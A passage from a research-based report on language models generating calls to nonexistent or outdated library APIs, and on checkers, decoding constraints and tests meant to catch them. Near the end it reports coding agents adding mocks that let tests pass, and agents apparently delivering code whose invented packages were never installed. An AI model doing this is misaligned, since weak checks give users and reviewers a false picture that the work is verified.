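The static tools detected 14 to 85 percent of library errors, depending on the model and the test set. They also raised many false alarms. Only 34 percent of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench failed, and Pyright missed 80 percent of the GPT-4 programs that failed.

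For the 600 failures the researchers examined by hand, the table gives the percentage that Mypy or Pyright flagged, the percentage flagged for the right reason, and the percentage the researchers thought a static method could ever catch.

| Test set | Problems | Libraries | Flagged | Right reason | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 7 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 945 | 79 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
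| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 139 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

Type checkers miss some failures because they depend on the data a program receives, such as a column that mixes numbers and text. They miss others because a library's type information is vague. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but the checkers accepted a list of pairs because the type information didn't rule it out.

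The upper limit of 48.5 to 77 percent applies to a sample that included failures caused by vague task descriptions and faulty tests, which no comparison with a library could detect. A static check should do much better on calls to functions that don't exist, provided it can identify which library each call refers to.

Faulty documentation can also cause a checker to reject valid code. One grammar rejected `tf.int32`, a real TensorFlow constant, because the descriptions it was built from did not define it.

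### From finding an error to fixing it

Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave the 5,502 programs that had failed to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it to repair them with or without a type checker's report. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8 percent to 85.3 percent without a checker and 82.1 percent with Pyright. The share that gave correct results rose much less, from 47.7 percent to 49.3 and 48.7 percent respectively. Most of the repaired programs no longer failed visibly but gave a wrong answer instead.

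On DS-1000, library errors also fell from 8.1 to 2.4 percent of the remaining failures for GPT-4 with Pyright. On ODEX the share rose from 13.7 to 16.0 percent, which could happen without any new library errors if o3-mini fixed other errors more often than library errors.

The grammar can prevent errors as well as detect them by blocking any token that would produce a call the library does not accept. The researchers tried this with three small open models on all three test sets. Library errors fell in six of the nine comparisons and rose in three, while the number of correct programs fell in six. The average response time rose from 22 to 35 seconds.

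In one case, the grammar stopped a model from passing the outdated `use_line_collection` parameter to Matplotlib's `stem` function. The model used real parameters instead, but it left out the one needed to make the chart horizontal, which the task required.

### Replacing a deprecated name

Automatic replacement, which is safer than model editing for simple renames, also works by checking a model's output. Wang and colleagues tested a version called ReplaceAPI, using their 145 pairs of old and new APIs. It replaces the old name with the new one and deletes everything that followed, so the model writes new arguments for the replacement.

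The researchers compared this with InsertPrompt, which doesn't change decoding. It adds a code comment that marks the old API as deprecated and names the replacement, then has the model generate a new completion. They tested both methods on code from functions that already used the new API, in cases where the model had written the old one. The table shows the percentage of completions that used the new name and the percentage that matched the programmer's original line, ignoring the names of result variables.

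| Model | ReplaceAPI, new name | ReplaceAPI, whole line | InsertPrompt, new name | InsertPrompt, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 92.1 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 8.9 |
| CodeGen-2B | 88.2 | 38.8 | 66.1 | 23.3 |
| CodeGen-6B | 85.2 | 43.5 | 77.4 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 99.6 | 31.7 | 93.5 | 24.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 90.9 | 42.2 | 85.3 | 29.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5 | 48.1 | 95.5 | 43.3 |
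| GPT-3.5 | not possible | not possible | 97.2 | 20.5 |

ReplaceAPI worked in over 85 percent of cases for every open model because it does not require the model to follow an instruction. InsertPrompt works only if the model follows the inserted comment, which the smallest CodeGen model usually did not. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B did much better, probably because its developers had trained it to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 nearly always adopted the new name but often used it differently from the original programmer. ReplaceAPI could not be used with GPT-3.5 because it needs control over decoding, which users did not have.

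Even a forced replacement can produce broken code. In one case, ReplaceAPI correctly replaced an outdated call with `tf.saved_model.load`, but CodeGen-2B continued the name to `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def`, which does not exist. ReplaceAPI also keeps the start of the line, so a line that assigns the two values returned by the old `torch.lstsq` to two variables will fail after the swap, because `torch.linalg.lstsq` returns four.

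### Invented code around a real function

Replacing an old method sometimes takes more than changing its name. On Android, the old method `setAudioStreamType` takes a single number, but its replacement, `setAudioAttributes`, takes an object that the program must first build in several steps. *Hallucination Inspector* tested models on 51 migrations that needed this kind of extra code, often called glue code.

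The prompts named both the old and new APIs, so the models did not have to find the replacement. Qwen2.5-32B still got 32 of the 51 migrations wrong, and 26 of those contained an invented name or a method called on the wrong kind of object. Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter coding model, got 36 wrong, 21 of them with one of these errors. In the audio example, a model used a nonexistent constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`.

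The checker builds an index of classes, methods and constants from the official Android specification. For a chain such as `f.g().h()`, it finds the type of `f`, checks that this type has a method `g`, then looks up what `g` returns so it can check `h`. It can check a snippet without the complete project.

Checking the code against the specification raised no false alarms, and it found 73 percent of the faulty Qwen migrations and 90 percent of the faulty Codestral ones. GPT-5 mini, asked to judge the same code, found 67 percent and 56 percent respectively, and half of the Codestral migrations it flagged had no invented names. Asking a second model is evidently a poor substitute for checking the specification. Measuring the code's similarity to a correct answer was no better, since one migration with an invented name scored 0.96 out of 1.

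The checker missed some arguments of the wrong type and some invented callbacks, which are functions that a program supplies for the library to call. The percentages are rough because they come from only 51 migrations and two models.

### Errors that survive execution

Running a program tests the library's actual behaviour, and the error messages can help a model correct itself, as in GitChameleon 2.0. But an outdated call may run without any message. Python ignores ordinary deprecation warnings by default unless code in the main program triggers them, according to the *warnings* page of its documentation. A deprecated call in another of the program's modules therefore produces no visible warning. *PEP 565*, the proposal behind the exception for the main program, acknowledges that hiding the warnings had made them much less effective at announcing breaking changes.

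*Environment-Aware Code Generation* shows that code can pass its tests while still using deprecated APIs. In migration tasks where both an old and a new API worked, code from Llama 3.1 8B passed the tests 64.63 percent of the time. Only 42.68 percent of its programs passed using current APIs alone, so about a third of the passing programs still relied on something deprecated.

A function can also change its behaviour without changing its signature. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites a study in which 68.1 percent of 1,519 breaking changes in npm packages were of this kind. Another study found 93 changed default values in scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas. One of these changes, to the default `gamma` in scikit-learn's `SVC` classifier, raised accuracy in one example from 0.05 to 0.82. Only a test that checks the results could catch a language model's wrong assumption about a default.

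Tests often replace the library with a mock, an imitation, so that they run quickly and without a network connection. By default, a Python mock accepts any method name. If a model writes `tidebook.next_high_tide(port)` and a test that mocks `tidebook`, the test can pass even though the function has never existed. The Python documentation's *unittest.mock* page describes the same problem with old APIs. It recommends the `autospec` setting, which copies names and parameters from the real library, so that calls that don't match them fail. The setting does not copy the library's behaviour, so a test would still pass if the code relied on a default that has since changed.

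Coding agents seem to add mocks to tests especially often. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025. Among the changes that touched tests, 36 percent of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. These figures include mocks of a project's own code, so they do not show how often a mock hid a false call to an outside library.

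A model may also recommend a real package that is the wrong one. The text-search library Haystack is now on PyPI as `haystack-ai`, but the name `haystack` also passes a registry lookup. Running the program may expose the mistake if the package lacks the expected functions. But if the package is malicious, installing it may already have run the attacker's code.

### How much agents catch

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how modern agents run build tools and tests repeatedly until they judge a task complete. This should remove most invented functions from the lines the agent runs, since calling a function that doesn't exist fails at once. It catches far fewer in rarely used branches, and none when the test command runs no tests.

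There is little direct evidence of how many false calls remain in finished work. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to models without agent tools, then manually repeated the ten that had produced the most invented packages with coding agents. Claude Code and Codex CLI invented about half as many packages as the models without tools. Cursor invented even fewer when it could search the web and retrieve current documentation, but it still invented some.

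Some of that improvement may be chance, because tasks chosen for unusually bad results tend to do better when repeated. The agents have also changed a lot since 2025. But nobody can install a package that does not exist, so the agents had apparently delivered code without installing every package it named. The ability to run code helps only if the agent actually runs it with the project's real dependencies.

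### Advice that nobody runs

A model can also make a false claim in an explanation, a setup guide or a spoken answer, where there is no program to fail. In one of Park's tests, OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a web application that crashed. The model advised installing `starlette-reverse-proxy`, which was not on PyPI. The user found out only by trying to install the package.

Instructions can spread before anyone tests them. The security company Aikido describes instructions for coding agents, probably written by a model, that named a non-existent npm package, `react-codeshift`. The name spread to 237 projects as people copied the instructions. After a researcher registered the name, the package received a few downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

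Software could also check the API names in explanations, but these are hard to tell apart from ordinary words. An early version of the detector in *Names Can Hurt* searched the model's whole response and mistook words such as "github" and "python" for packages to install. The researchers then limited it to code blocks, which removed most of the false alarms but left package names in the surrounding text unchecked.
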